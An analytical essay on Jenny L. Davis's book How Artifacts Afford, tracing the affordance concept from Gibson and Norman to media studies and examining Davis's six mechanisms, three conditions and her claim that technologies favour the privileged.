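# Jenny L. Davis's How Artifacts Afford: the argument, the framework and its reception

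## The book and the idea of affordance before it

*How Artifacts Afford*, by Jenny L. Davis, is a book of about two hundred pages on how made things, from fences to social media platforms, shape what people do without determining it. Davis was a sociologist at the Australian National University when MIT Press published it in August 2020, in the series Design Thinking, Design Theory. A paperback followed in March 2025. The book takes up the existing idea of affordance, which in its loosest sense means what a thing makes possible for someone: a chair affords sitting. Researchers had mostly used the idea to ask what an object affords, whereas Davis asks how it affords, for whom and under what circumstances. She answers "how" with six mechanisms: artifacts request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse and allow. She answers the rest with three conditions: what people know, what they are able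 to do, and how far norms and institutions support them in doing it.

By 2020 the word "affordance" was more than fifty years old and meant different things in different academic fields. Davis divided its history into three periods in a conversation with Kevin Laddapong, *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*. It began in psychology with James J. Gibson, moved into design with Donald Norman in the 1980s and 1990s, and spread through research on digital technologies from the early 2000s. Much of the confusion Davis wants to fix began when the word moved from one field to the next.

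### Gibson: an animal and its surroundings

Gibson studied visual perception. During the Second World War he researched aircraft identification and how training films convey information. *James Jerome Gibson*, a memoir of him from National Academies Press, treats this work as central to his later approach. Davis traces the roots of affordance to Gibson's efforts in the same period to understand how pilots dealt with their aircraft. His later approach, ecological psychology, studies an animal and its environment together and puts little emphasis on information processing inside the animal's head.

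In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*, Gibson defined the affordances of the environment as "what it offers the animal, what it provides or furnishes", for good or ill. He wrote that he had made up the noun because no existing term referred to both the environment and the animal in the way he needed. In his plainest example, a person can sit on a surface that is level, flat, rigid, wide enough and about knee-high, whatever its colour and whether it is a rock ledge or a couch. What counts as knee-high depends on the person, so a bench that an adult can sit on may be something a toddler has to climb. For this reason, Gibson would not classify affordances as either "objective" or "subjective".

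Gibson also had a theory of how animals find out what things afford, which later users of the word mostly dropped. He thought that the light reaching the eye already carries enough structure to specify that a surface is "sit-on-able", so people see the use of a thing directly. On the usual account of perception, the senses deliver bare sensations, and the mind adds memory and inference until it has a picture of a usable object. In *Affordances*, Chemero (2024) uses an ant and a glob of honey to show which steps Gibson's theory makes unnecessary. If the ant perceives that the glob is edible, it can eat without having to identify honey, remember that honey contains sugar and that it can eat sugars, and infer that it can eat this.

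In the first published experiment on affordances, Warren (1984) asked people to judge whether they could climb stairs of systematically varied heights. Their judgments were correct and depended on the length of their legs. This is good evidence that people see their surroundings in proportion to their own bodies, but weaker evidence that they do so directly, since a fast unconscious inference could yield the same answers.

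Davis describes Gibson as an opponent of gestalt psychology. Gibson did reject its explanation of why objects seem to invite actions, but he started from an observation by the gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka. Koffka had written that a postbox "invites" the mailing of a letter, and he called this pull "demand character". He thought the postbox had it only when someone had a letter to post. Gibson argued that the postbox affords letter-mailing all the time, to any letter-writing human in a community with a postal system, and that a person's needs affect only whether he or she pays attention to it.

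Davis told Laddapong that Gibson introduced the concept of affordance in 1979, and Chemero gives the same year. Gibson published the full theory that year, but the word appeared about thirteen years earlier. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* dates the term to the 1960s, when Gibson wanted a substitute for "value" as philosophers use it, and Newcastle University's *Affordances Theory* follows the idea from a 1966 work through a 1977 essay to the 1979 book. Davis knew the earlier source, since *Theorizing Affordances* (Davis and Chouinard, 2016), the article in which she first set out her framework, quotes Gibson's 1966 definition.

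Gibson also didn't give affordance a single clear meaning. As Chemero points out, he sometimes wrote as if affordances were properties of objects and sometimes as if they were relations between objects and perceivers. In 1981 Turvey and colleagues defined them as properties of the kind philosophers call dispositions. An intact pane of glass is fragile because it would break if struck. In the same way, a staircase is climbable, and this property pairs with the animal's ability to climb, which is called an "effectivity". Climbing can happen when the two meet. Chemero and Stoffregen argued in 2003 for relational definitions instead, and Koutamanis (2025) was still comparing the competing definitions. All sides kept Gibson's view that an affordance is out in the world and is not an idea in someone's mind.

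### Norman and the designers

That shared understanding ended when designers took up the word. Norman used it in 1988 in *The Psychology of Everyday Things*, which most readers now know as *The Design of Everyday Things*. In Davis's summary, he cast the designer as a psychologist whose task is to tell users, through the design, how they ought to use an object. Door hardware is the standard example. Gaver (1991) explained in *Technology Affordances* that a thin vertical handle positions the hand and arm for easy pulling, while a flat plate makes pushing easier.

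For this purpose the user's beliefs matter a great deal. Suppose someone walks into a room that contains an armchair and a softball. On Gibson's definition, the armchair affords throwing, if the visitor is strong enough, and the ball affords sitting on. On Norman's, the objects afford what the visitor is likely to think of doing with them, which is sitting in the chair and throwing the ball. (A design guide from QUT, an Australian university, uses a similar example with a tennis ball.) Chemero even says that affordances in Norman's sense are a kind of mental representation, closer to Koffka's demand characters than to anything in Gibson.

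Norman's first definition covered both the "perceived and actual properties" of a thing, and McGrenere and Ho (2000), in *Affordances*, found it ambiguous. Norman came to agree. He recalled writing *Affordance, Conventions, and Design* (Norman, 1999) after losing patience with an online discussion in which designers wrote sentences like "I put an affordance there". In *Affordances and Design*, he took part of the blame and conceded that he should have written "perceived affordance", because designers care more about what the user perceives than about what is actually true. Every computer screen affords touching, including the many that do not respond, so the useful question is whether the user thinks that touching or clicking a certain spot will do anything. He added that what a user does with a scroll bar is a matter of learned convention, not affordance.

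Norman's next correction was to introduce the term "signifier", which he used in *Signifiers, not affordances* (2008) for any physically perceivable cue, whether or not someone put it there on purpose. A traveller who runs onto a station platform and finds it empty can guess that the train has gone, even though nobody designed the empty platform as a message. The cue is less reliable at a busy station. Norman told designers to forget affordances and provide signifiers. By the 2013 revision of his book he wanted both, with affordances determining which actions are possible and signifiers showing people where to perform them.

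Much earlier, Gaver, who worked at a Rank Xerox laboratory in Cambridge, had treated an affordance as independent of the information about it. A perceptible affordance is one that people can see. A hidden affordance has no visible sign, as when brush covers a pit that a walker could fall into. A false affordance is a visible sign of an action that isn't possible, such as a handle that suggests pulling a locked door. Gaver also followed Gibson in leaving culture out of the concept. He thought culture and experience may draw attention to certain affordances but do not create them. Davis disagrees with both men, since she counts cultural and institutional support as part of what determines what an artifact affords a particular person.

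### A middle way for digital media research

Communication researchers, who took up the term in large numbers after 2000, had long argued over technological determinism and radical constructivism. Technological determinism is the view that technology by itself fixes how people act and how society develops. Radical constructivism is the view that a technology has no force of its own, and that what it is and does depends entirely on how people interpret and use it. Determinists have trouble explaining why the same platform turns out so differently in two groups of friends, while constructivists have trouble explaining why millions of people with little in common behave alike on it. The term "affordance" appealed to communication researchers because it let them accept that a technology influences people's behavior while still leaving them some choice.

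Social Media Collective's *New Directions in Affordance Theory* (2015) describes this middle ground and a study that tried to work on it. Nancy Baym and a co-author interviewed romantic partners who used Couple, an app its makers promoted as a social network of two. Users of Couple know little about how anyone else uses it, so the researchers could study how people worked out for themselves what it was good for. Interviewees located the app's affordances at several levels, from the infrastructure and the device down to a single feature. They often described these affordances as either choices or constraints, and the researchers linked the two framings to different ways of accounting for the app's material structure.

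Peter Nagy and Gina Neff, writing in the same journal issue, argued that communication research had strayed from the middle ground toward the social side. They said scholars wrote about what users get out of a technology, or used "affordance" as another word for "feature", and overlooked what a system does without its users' knowledge. One of their examples was Facebook's News Feed. Eslami and colleagues had found in 2015 that more than half of the Facebook users they studied did not know that an algorithm chose which posts they saw. Many of these users blamed themselves for missing friends' important news.

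Nagy and Neff proposed the term "imagined affordance" for what emerges between users' expectations, the material workings of the technology and its designers' intentions. The expectations count even when they are wrong. The term fits the News Feed case well, because people acted on their mistaken picture of the feed. But it also makes Gaver's distinction between an affordance and a belief about an affordance very hard to draw.

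Evans, Pearce, Vitak and colleagues (2017), by contrast, tightened the term in *Explicating Affordances*. They examined 82 works of communication research and found, among other inconsistencies, that some authors discussed a particular affordance without engaging earlier scholarship on it, while others listed affordances without developing them. They then required that an affordance be neither a feature of the object nor an outcome of using it, and that it vary. For a staircase, the steps and their angle are features, and a person's arrival on the upper floor is an outcome. The affordance is how readily the steps take that person up, which can be greater or smaller. Likewise, a "share" button is a feature and the rumour that spreads when people press it is an outcome, so neither is an affordance.

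Davis builds on this distinction. She and Chouinard borrowed this definition because they thought another one would only make the literature more confusing. The book's published summary also describes affordances, in Davis's terms, as mediating between a technology's features and the outcomes of engaging with it.

### Three criticisms

Davis and Chouinard started from three complaints in the literature: that scholars defined affordance confusingly, treated an artifact as either affording an action or not, and wrote as if all users were the same.

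Definitions of affordance were so confused that one critic, Oliver, argued in 2005 for abandoning the term. The confusion continued after Davis's book was published. In *Defining affordances in social media research*, Ronzhyn, Cardenal and Batlle Rubio (2023) still reported that the concept was blurred, and *Reconsidering a multivalent concept* (2023) found inconsistent terms across communication studies.

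Kaptelinin and Nardi (2012), in *Affordances in HCI*, saw a deeper problem than careless usage. Researchers in human–computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, often praised Gibson's concept, complained that he had kept it too narrow, and then extended it to culture, motivation or society. Kaptelinin and Nardi replied that the narrowness was part of the theory. Gibson wanted to explain how animals, including humans, perceive their surroundings, and he was not especially interested in affordances apart from their perception. He held that animals perceive affordances directly, that affordances do not depend on the perceiver's current needs, and that natural and cultural environments are not separate.

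They argued that a theory of that kind has little to offer on technology because it does not explain how people hand tools down and improve them over generations, or how using a tool changes what a person can do. They also said it does not deal with machines whose controls are far removed from the part that does the work, as in power tools and even more so in software. They concluded that the concept cannot be "upgraded" without becoming something else, and recommended keeping the general idea of possibilities for action but rebuilding it on a theory of action through cultural means.

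If they are right, Davis's framework is not a refinement of Gibson's theory, but little in the framework depends on its being one. The definition that Davis and Chouinard borrowed does not refer to ambient light or direct perception, and the framework's vocabulary of requests and demands is closer to Koffka's account of the postbox than to Gibson's. The objection is stronger against writers who claim to be restoring what Gibson meant.

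Many empirical studies list what a technology affords as if each item were either present or absent. McGrenere and Ho had argued in 2000 that affordances come in degrees, so that a flight of stairs can be easy, hard or impossible to climb, depending on its design. Davis and Chouinard agreed, but objected that "degrees" gives an analyst very little to work with. They tried to name the gradations with their mechanisms.

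Davis and Chouinard also argued that researchers wrote about a single generic user, even though affordances had been defined as relative to someone ever since Gibson's example of the seat. Davis later described the fault to Laddapong as an implicit assumption of "universal subjects". The habit goes back to Gibson, who noticed that a postbox depends on a postal system, which is a social institution, but credited everyone older than six with knowing what a postbox is for and where to find the closest one. Research on digital inequality had meanwhile documented that people with different access, skills and social networks get quite different things out of the same features of computers and the internet.

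## Six ways an artifact can affect what people do

Davis's mechanisms began with a question from a student, who asked during a class discussion of affordances how a wooden privacy fence differs from a rope around the edge of a property. Both keep people off the land, so a list of what each affords would have the same entry. Davis and her students decided that the fence tells people to stay off, while the rope politely asks. She told this story in a blog post on The Society Pages, a sociology website, on 16 February 2015, and argued that researchers should describe how forcefully a technology steers people as well as where it steers them.

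The verbs are figures of speech, since a rope doesn't want anything. Davis and Chouinard trace demands and refusals back to the people who design and code things. The rope also works only on people who know what it stands for. Koutamanis (2025), in *The Case for Design Affordances*, gives the example of a museum that cordons off a chair to show that it is an exhibit. He points out that the rope gets its meaning from fences, which physically block people.

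### From four terms to six

The post had two pairs of terms. "Request" and "demand" described bids that an artifact places on its user. "Allow" and "encourage" described its response to something the user already wanted to do. Davis called the typology rudimentary and asked readers to suggest changes.

It lacked a word for hindrance. Her definition of "encourage" mentioned discouraging other actions, but only as a side effect. "Allow" covered anything a design permits with indifference "or even disapproval". Her example was a Keurig coffee machine, which brews single cups from sealed pods. An owner could run water through the same pod twice, although nothing about the machine encouraged it.

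Davis and Chouinard added "discourage" and "refuse" in their 2016 article, subtitled *From Request to Refuse*. This gave disapproval its own term and moved "allow" to the middle. They describe allowing as ambivalent in one place and indifferent in another, though, and grant that a faint allowance can shade into discouragement. The meaning of "allow" seems to have settled by the time of Davis's book. Iga Kozlowska, a sociologist at Microsoft who summarised the book, describes allowing as neutral, with nothing pressing the user either way. Chapter 4 discusses requests and demands together, then encouragement, discouragement and refusal, and gives "allow" its own section.

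### Telling the six apart

An artifact *requests* an action when it pushes people toward the action but leaves them an easy way to do otherwise. Facebook in 2015 requested a profile picture by sending reminders and suggesting images, but an account without a picture still worked. A speed bump requests slow driving, because a driver who keeps up speed gets a jolt and perhaps a damaged car but can still get across.

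An artifact *demands* something when people can't use it otherwise. New users couldn't finish registering on Facebook until they chose a gender category, and Keurig's machine worked only with Keurig-brand pods.

An artifact *encourages* an action when it makes that action easy and appealing compared with the alternatives. Facebook encouraged posting by putting a box in the centre of the page with the prompt "What's on your mind?" Encouragement helps a person do something they already have in mind, whereas a request prompts them to start. The difference can be slight, since the same box encourages a user who came to post and requests a post from one who came only to read. Davis and Chouinard accept that one feature can do both.

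An artifact *discourages* an action when it leaves the action available but makes it take more effort. The article compares two dating apps of its time. Tinder limited biographies to 500 characters and let users accept or reject people with a swipe, which discouraged careful consideration. Hotline made users telephone each other before a match could proceed, which discouraged impulsive choices.

An artifact *refuses* an action when it makes that action impossible with ordinary effort. Some cars will not lock their doors while the engine is on, the key is in the ignition and the gear is in park, even if the driver presses the lock button.

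Finally, an artifact *allows* actions that it leaves open without pushing people toward them. Facebook's status box accepted short quips and long stories, cheerful or gloomy. The company clearly wanted people to post, so the box encouraged posting, but it allowed any mood. An analyst therefore has to say which action each verb applies to.

### One form, six mechanisms

The post illustrated requests and demands with an online sign-up form. Red stars marked the required fields, and the other fields were optional. The article extended the example to most of the other mechanisms. The version below adds details and an example of discouragement, which the article's form doesn't have.

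| Mechanism | What happens in the form |
|---|---|
| Request | A blank for a phone number has no star. The form goes through without it. |
| Demand | A blank for an e-mail address has a star. Nobody can sign up without filling it in. |
| Encourage | A customer who is happy to give full details finds every blank labelled and in a sensible order. |
| Discourage | A customer who doesn't want advertising has to open a second page and untick a box there. |
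| Refuse | A customer presses "submit" with the e-mail blank empty, and the form doesn't go through. |
| Allow | A customer can type in capitals or lower case. |

The demand and the refusal come from the same piece of programming, a check that runs when someone presses the button. The star only tells customers about the check. If the designer deleted the star, the form would demand just as much, but customers would find out later. Davis and Chouinard make the general point that whatever demands one thing refuses everything else. Requests overlap with the other group too. A speed bump that requests slow driving also discourages fast driving.

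The six terms are less independent than a list suggests. The article calls them reference points along a continuum, but they fit better on two scales that meet at "allow". One runs from allow through request to demand, and the other from refuse through discourage and allow to encourage. Most restrictions can be described on either scale, depending on whose position the analyst wants to describe. "The form demands an e-mail address" describes what every customer has to provide, while "The form refuses people without an e-mail address" identifies the people who lose out. Davis wants to know for whom an artifact affords something, which is a good reason to keep both words.

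### If people can get round a demand

Davis conceded in the post that people can resist a demand, though this may be hard. An iPhone owner could "jailbreak" the phone, removing the restrictions that gave Apple sole control of distribution. A very determined coffee drinker might make a K-cup at home. She needs this concession because an inescapable demand would bring back technological determinism. But it makes a demand look like a request that is harder to resist.

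Davis and Chouinard say that workarounds to a request remain plausible, whereas under a demand one path "seems inevitable" and leaving it takes intention and work. This is a difference of degree, and they don't say how much effort separates a demand from a request. A path may also seem inevitable to one person but not to another.

One could draw a sharper line between requests and demands than Davis does. If a person can decline to do what the artifact pushes for and still carry on using it, without tampering with it, the push was a request. The Facebook user without a picture could carry on, and so can the driver who takes the speed bump too fast. The gender box made a demand, because the person who left it empty could not continue.

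By this test, most of the workarounds do not count against the demand. Some people comply with it but defeat its purpose. The article mentions Facebook users who picked a gender category at odds with how they presented themselves, and Twitter users who got around the 140-character limit then in force by splitting a long story across several tweets. The Facebook users still ticked a box, and each tweet was within the limit. Other people change the artifact. A jailbroken phone no longer makes the demand, but it did when Apple sold it. The homemade K-cup is a case of compliance if the machine accepts it as genuine.

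The test works less well for the original example, the fence. A trespasser isn't trying to use the fence, so the test's question of whether use is prevented doesn't apply, and an agile person can climb a wooden fence without altering it. Davis and Chouinard contrast the rope with an electric fence instead, which is more convincing but doesn't remove the problem. For barriers, an analyst has to go back to judging how much effort it takes to get past them, and "strongly discourages" is probably the more accurate description of a tall wooden fence.

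### Who decides which verb applies

The first commenter on the post, writing as Comradde PhysioProffe, had found that an iPad made far more demands for conformity than a PC, and had concluded that Android was a better fit. The commenter asked whether there was any realistic objective standard for categorizing an affordance, or whether the choice was inescapably subjective. Using Facebook's gender requirement as an example, the commenter suggested that some people might feel the absence of that requirement as a demand to tolerate a social environment in which gender identity mattered too little.

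Davis's reply, developed in her article with Chouinard, is that the categories are an analytic tool with porous boundaries and were never meant to be objective in that way. Two people who read a situation differently may reasonably disagree about whether the same push is a request or a demand. In a later interview with Laddapong, she called the mechanisms "categorical hooks" and also said that ordinary people can use the vocabulary to show "unambiguously" what harm a technology does. That second claim is hard to reconcile with porous boundaries, because a company accused of making a demand could answer that it reads the feature as a request.

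She could have given the commenter a stronger answer. In asking about Facebook, the commenter confused how strongly a feature pressures people with whether they welcome the pressure. The sign-up page required everyone to fill in the gender box, including people who were glad to do so. If Facebook had dropped the requirement, some users might have liked the site less, but the form would not have required anything new of them. Disagreement about whether a requirement is welcome doesn't show that the requirement itself is a matter of opinion.

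Another early commenter, Nathan Jurgenson, improved the question by asking for whom a request is a request and not a demand. The answer can differ between users and still be a fact about each of them, just as a shelf can be within one person's reach but not another's. Davis's three conditions deal with this variation.

It is often easy, then, to check a demand or refusal by naming the person and the action and seeing whether the artifact works. Requests, encouragement and discouragement are harder to check. A prompt encourages posting if people post more, or more readily, than they would without it, and nobody can establish that by looking at the prompt. Cases in which the verb's object is a social result are harder still. In the abstract of her conference talk *‘Affordances’ for Machine Learning*, Davis (2022) describes technologies as requesting and refusing "technical and social outcomes",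 and she spoke to Laddapong of systems that encourage autonomy and equity. People can disagree about what equity is before they even ask whether a system encourages it, so the commenter's worry stands in these cases.

### Six verbs and a measured scale

Ecological psychologists already have a quantitative way of grading affordances. In older experiments, they looked for a critical point, such as the narrowest doorway a person can walk through, and treated everything beyond it as impossible. Franchak and Adolph (2014), in *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions*, objected that researchers had defined this point differently. Some used a person's best performance, and others used success on 50, 67 or 75 per cent of trials. People also don't move exactly the same way twice, so near the limit they sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

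They proposed to measure the whole curve. The researcher has someone try openings of many widths, records how often the person gets through each without turning the shoulders, and fits a function to the results. In their example it is

p(w) = Φ((w − μ) / σ),

where p(w) is the chance of getting through an opening of width w and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which climbs from 0 to 1 in an S shape. The threshold μ is the width at which the person succeeds half the time, and σ measures how gradually failure gives way to success. A narrow-shouldered woman had a threshold of 46.6 cm and a broad-shouldered man one of 55.2 cm. The man's performance was also more variable. On those curves a 50 cm opening lets the woman through almost every time and the man almost never.

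Other ecological psychologists reject the interpretation. A blog reply, *Affordances are not probabilistic functions* (2014), argues that the affordance is a fixed property of the world and that only people's performance is probabilistic. A tired walker may sway more and need a wider gap, but the doorway hasn't changed. This objection matters less than it might seem for a comparison with Davis, because the definition she borrowed places an affordance between a feature and an outcome, and the curve connects the width of the opening to the rate of success.

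The measured scale gives more detail than the six verbs. "Discourages" covers both an opening that someone fails to get through one time in ten and an opening that the same person fails to get through nine times in ten. A curve distinguishes the two and also lets researchers find out what makes the difference. When Franchak and Adolph pooled data on 178 infants walking down slopes, the infants' walking experience predicted the steepness they could manage better than their age did. Researchers could not have found this by sorting slopes into those that allow walking and those that discourage it.

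The curve leaves out the effect of the rope. Almost any adult can step over a rope at knee height, so the chance of success is close to 1 with or without the rope, yet the rope keeps people off. Franchak and Adolph do go somewhat beyond ability, pointing out that people also weigh the consequences of failure. Infants and adults alike are more cautious on a ledge, where they could fall, than in a doorway, where they could only get stuck. But any consequences of stepping over the rope, perhaps embarrassment or an angry owner, follow from success rather than failure.

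Some ecological psychologists have seen the same gap. *Affordances can invite behavior* explains that Gibson thought of the environment as a set of possibilities for action, not as a collection of causes that push an animal around. Its title indicates a revision of that view. In *The Field of Invitations*, Withagen (2023) argues that explaining some of our behaviour requires distinguishing what an environment affords from what it invites. Davis's "request" and "encourage" are close to his invitations, whereas "refuse" is about possibility in Gibson's sense. Her list puts invitations and possibilities under one heading, which is convenient for describing a website but hides that they need different evidence.

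That evidence could be numerical too. For a refusal, a researcher can measure how often people succeed when they try. For a request, a researcher can compare how many people comply when they could easily have done something else with how many would have done the same thing anyway. Neither the post nor the article proposes such a count, but the verbs are compatible with one. With the rope, a researcher would count how many people cross the boundary when it is up and how many cross when it is down.

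## Who the user is, and where power comes in

In his 2015 comment on The Society Pages, Nathan Jurgenson asked "for whom" and expected the answer to vary with people's social position, vulnerabilities and skills. He also thought the question could bring power into theories of technology that had handled it poorly. The following year, Davis and Chouinard answered it with three conditions that determine which of the six mechanisms a person encounters: perception, dexterity, and cultural and institutional legitimacy.

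McGrenere and Ho wrote in 2000 that affordances vary in how easy they are to act on and how clear the information about them is. Davis and Chouinard adapted these ideas into two conditions that describe the user, and added a third, legitimacy.

*Perception* is what a person knows about a technology's functions. Gmail long had a feature for unsending a message, but it was several clicks deep in the advanced settings, and neither Davis nor Chouinard knew about it. By their account, Google allowed other people to unsend mail but refused the two of them. Gaver would have called this a hidden affordance. Knowledge can also weaken a demand. A sign warning of an electric fence demands that walkers keep away, but it only requests this of a walker who has seen cows touch the fence unharmed.

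*Dexterity* is a person's physical and mental ability to operate a technology. Stairs encourage, or at least allow, people who walk to use the upper floors, but refuse people in wheelchairs, even though they know what stairs are for. A phone app that requests a user's location demands it from someone who can't work the privacy settings.

*Cultural and institutional legitimacy* is how far norms, laws and institutions support a person in using a technology. A car encourages a licensed driver to drive and refuses, or at least discourages, an unlicensed one. Custom can have a similar effect. Davis and Chouinard point out that many American women born before the 1950s never learned to drive, or drove only when they had to. They had the legal right, but jokes about women drivers discouraged them, while the culture encouraged men.

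Legitimacy takes the idea of affordance furthest from the object, and it covers two situations. A car runs just as well for an unlicensed driver, who only risks a penalty, so "discourages" is the better word. A postbox in a town with no postal service can't get anyone's letter delivered, because it needs the service to work, so "refuses" is accurate. Davis and Chouinard call each condition necessary but insufficient for working out how an artifact affords. An analyst may well need to ask about all three, but a user can sometimes manage without legitimacy. Their example of a thief who hot-wires a car shows this.

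### Three people and a benefits form

Suppose a housing office takes claims for rent support only through its website. The form asks applicants to prove their income by connecting their bank account, but a small link at the foot of the page lets them upload payslips instead. Everyone must also enter an identity document number. For an applicant who sees the link, can use it and has a passport, the form requests the bank connection and encourages the claim with clear labels and a progress bar.

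Ana doesn't know that she can upload payslips instead. She would rather not let the office look through her spending, but she thinks she has no choice, so the request made to others is a demand to her.

Ben is blind and uses a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud and lets him operate it from the keyboard. A friend has told him about the payslips, but the upload button responds only to a mouse, so he faces the same demand as Ana. If the bank page has the same fault, the form refuses his claim.

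Carla can find and operate everything, but the office doesn't accept her identity papers, so the form that encourages other people to claim refuses her.

If an analyst wrote only that the form "refuses" Ben and Carla, the office would not know what to do. A developer can repair Ben's button, and moving the link would help Ana, but no change to the page will help Carla while the office keeps its rule. This is a good practical reason to record the condition along with the mechanism.

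The conditions also overlap, and Davis and Chouinard say that nobody can fully separate them in practice. If Ben's screen reader skipped the payslip link, he might never have learned of the option, so a problem of dexterity would also have become one of perception. The office may have missed the fault because it thought of blind claimants as exceptions and never tested the form with one, which is a matter of legitimacy. The women who never learned to drive also lacked the skill because of a norm. An analyst who records only "lacks dexterity" may therefore miss the cause.

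### Dexterity and effectivities

Ecological psychologists call what a person brings to an artifact "effectivity", a more exact term than "dexterity". It means a capacity for action at a given moment or, in a stricter version that Koutamanis cites, a specific combination of the functions of an animal's tissues and organs with reference to an environment. Koutamanis complains that recent writers leave effectivities out or replace them with vaguer words, such as Davis and Chouinard's "dexterity". He thinks this critically weakens affordance theory, because a main reason for using the theory in design is to understand users better than stereotypes and basic ergonomics allow. Designers also have to keep up with abilities that change quickly, as when people learned to type on phones with their thumbs.

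The criticism is fair in Ben's case. Saying he lacks dexterity is vague and perhaps untrue, since he may complete a well-built form faster than many sighted people. A developer would learn more from being told, for example, that he can hear the page and press keys but cannot follow a pointer.

The broader word, "dexterity", has some use in a social account because it covers both a stiff hand and a lack of computer training, so a sociologist can ask which groups tend to have either. But the separate condition of legitimacy provides most of what such an account needs. Carla has every capacity the form calls for, and even an exact description of her abilities would not explain why she gets no money. Davis could probably replace "dexterity" with "effectivities" and lose little. Koutamanis also counts culture among the constraints that add or remove possibilities for action, but his examples,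 such as traffic lights, mostly apply to everyone alike. Davis's legitimacy condition is meant for rules and customs that treat people differently.

### The argument about privilege

Davis told Laddapong that she starts the book by assuming two things: technologies carry human values, and they influence how people relate to one another. Together with the three conditions, this gives an argument that runs roughly as follows:

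1. People who make a technology build their values into it, along with their assumptions about who will use it.
2. Users differ in knowledge, ability and social support, and these differences tend to follow existing inequalities.
3. Makers who pay no attention to this design for the kind of person they regard as normal.
4. The technology therefore works best for people who are already well placed, unless someone intervenes.

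Iga Kozlowska opens her summary of Davis's book with a quotation that states the conclusion: "if left unchecked, technologies will arc toward privilege and normality."

The claim about makers matters most, and Davis had defended it years earlier in *Technologically Embodied Privilege* (The Society Pages, 2011). She distinguished explicit bias, which someone builds in for a political purpose, from "seamless" bias, which makers build in without noticing because they think from the standpoint of the person society treats as the default. Her main example came from the architect Michael Graves, who was paralysed by an illness in 2003 and spent a long time in hospitals. From his wheelchair he couldn't reach light switches or taps, and some rooms were too small to turn in. The designers had worked from the experience of people who could walk, presumably without meaning to make life harder for patients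 in wheelchairs. When Graves began designing hospital rooms himself, he made his staff spend time in wheelchairs.

### McLuhan, actor-network theory and Winner

Chapter 3 of Davis's book develops this argument through earlier theories of how technologies affect people. It starts with Marshall McLuhan, the media theorist known for "the medium is the message". He wanted people to study the effects of a medium itself, not only its content, and warned that people who accept those effects without noticing them end up in "prisons without walls".

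Actor-network theory treats both people and things as participants in networks. Bruno Latour, one of its founders, held that a gun and the person who fires it share responsibility for a killing, and he rejected both the view that guns kill and the view that people do. In her 2015 post, Davis agreed with McLuhan and Latour that technologies shape what people do, but she thought critics were right to call both approaches deterministic, since people make technologies and can work around them.

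That charge fits actor-network theory poorly. Brey (2005), in *Artifacts as Social Agents*, describes the theory as a hybrid of realism and social constructivism, in which an artifact gets its properties and its power to act from its place in a network. Davis may have come to a similar view, since this section of the book is titled "Overcoming Technological Determinism". Her other complaint is harder to answer. She argues, following the psychologist Ernst Schraube, that actor-network theorists neglect the human origin of technology and people's responsibility for it.

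For power, Davis turns to the political theorist Langdon Winner. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) took up the claim that people can judge machines and structures for how they "embody specific forms of power and authority", as well as for their efficiency and side effects. His best-known example is Robert Moses's low bridges on Long Island. In Winner's telling, they kept out buses, and therefore many of the Black New Yorkers who depended on public transport to reach the parks. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, report that Davis presents her book as extending Winner's "classic work". Winner wrote about what technologies require, while Davis's vocabulary also covers weaker kinds of influence. In her terms, the bridges refuse buses, allow cars, and discourage people without a car from visiting.

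Brey objects that the bridges discriminate only in a certain setting, and would not if buses were lower or if Black residents had been no poorer than white ones. He adds that they now discriminate against owners of camper vans, which Moses is very unlikely to have planned. Brey concludes that artifacts rarely if ever have inherent political consequences. This is a serious problem for Winner's further claim that some technologies, such as the atom bomb, need authoritarian control in any society. It is a much smaller problem for Davis, whose conditions already make a bridge's effect depend on who wants to pass under it.

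### Technology as materialized action

According to the book's abstract, Davis "views technology as materialized action". The phrase comes from Schraube's *Technology as Materialized Action and Its Ambivalences* (2009), in which he rejected the common picture of technologies as unproblematic means to an end. Davis explained Schraube's reasoning in a 2012 post on The Society Pages. Schraube started from the psychologist Klaus Holzkamp's view that people put their needs and purposes into the things they make. He thought Holzkamp had overlooked what those things then do to people, and used actor-network theory to account for it. Holzkamp's theory, in turn, added the human responsibility missing from actor-network theory.

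Davis used roads to illustrate how something people build can have effects of its own while people remain responsible for it. People build roads because they need to work, trade and see one another across long distances. Once the roads exist, people can live in suburbs, far from their relatives and jobs, but then they need a car or a bus pass to get anywhere.

Davis's debt to Schraube is therefore large and long-standing. The 2015 post that introduced the mechanisms linked to his article with the words "but humans created these artifacts". Davis's contribution was to join his account of technology to a vocabulary for describing particular cases.

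Part of this position also follows from a simpler claim in *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), that affordances can matter morally even when artifacts have no intentions or agency, because they shape how people are inclined to act. That is enough to justify examining the housing office's form. Materialized action adds that somebody made the form and should answer for it.

Schraube also thought that the decisive effects of a thing are often ones nobody imagined or intended, which fits awkwardly with the claim about privilege. If he is right, it isn't obvious why unplanned effects should favor the privileged. Davis could reply that an effect may surprise its maker and still be predictable to others. A wheelchair user, for example, could have told the hospital's architects about the taps. This reply works for problems of access, but less well for broad social changes such as the growth of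 suburbs.

### How much of the politics is in the framework

Davis told Laddapong that her opening assumption "overlays" the framework with a critical lens. Zach Kaiser, who teaches design at Michigan State University, also treated the framework and the lens as separate when he praised the framework "combined with her explicit orientation to the politics of technology" in remarks published by The Society Pages. Researchers can use the framework without much of the lens. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (2024) adopts the framework and illustrates its conditions with users of different technical literacy and with settings of high or low pressure, neither of which need involve power.

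The framework can't produce a political verdict by itself. Davis and Chouinard mention a car ignition that won't start until the driver passes a breath test. It refuses drunk drivers and allows sober ones, and few people would call that unjust. An analyst needs a premise about what the housing office owes Carla before concluding that it wrongs her. The conditions do make the analyst more likely to notice her, because asking about legitimacy means finding out whose papers the office accepts.

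Davis illustrates her claim that technologies "arc toward privilege" with hospital rooms and websites built first for people who can see and hear. These examples show that the pattern exists, but because she chose them as illustrations, they can't show how common it is or establish the claim as a prediction. Koutamanis gives some independent support, reporting that designers anticipate other people's behaviour partly from their own experience, and that architects and the users of their buildings perceive affordances differently. A designer who relies on personal experience will probably serve similar people best.

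But the word "unchecked" makes the claim hard to refute, because a defender can always say that somebody must have checked any product that serves disadvantaged people well. A fair test would define a check in advance, perhaps as a legal duty to test with disabled users, and compare products made with and without it. Until someone does this on a large scale, the claim is better treated as a reasonable premise for deciding where to look for harm.

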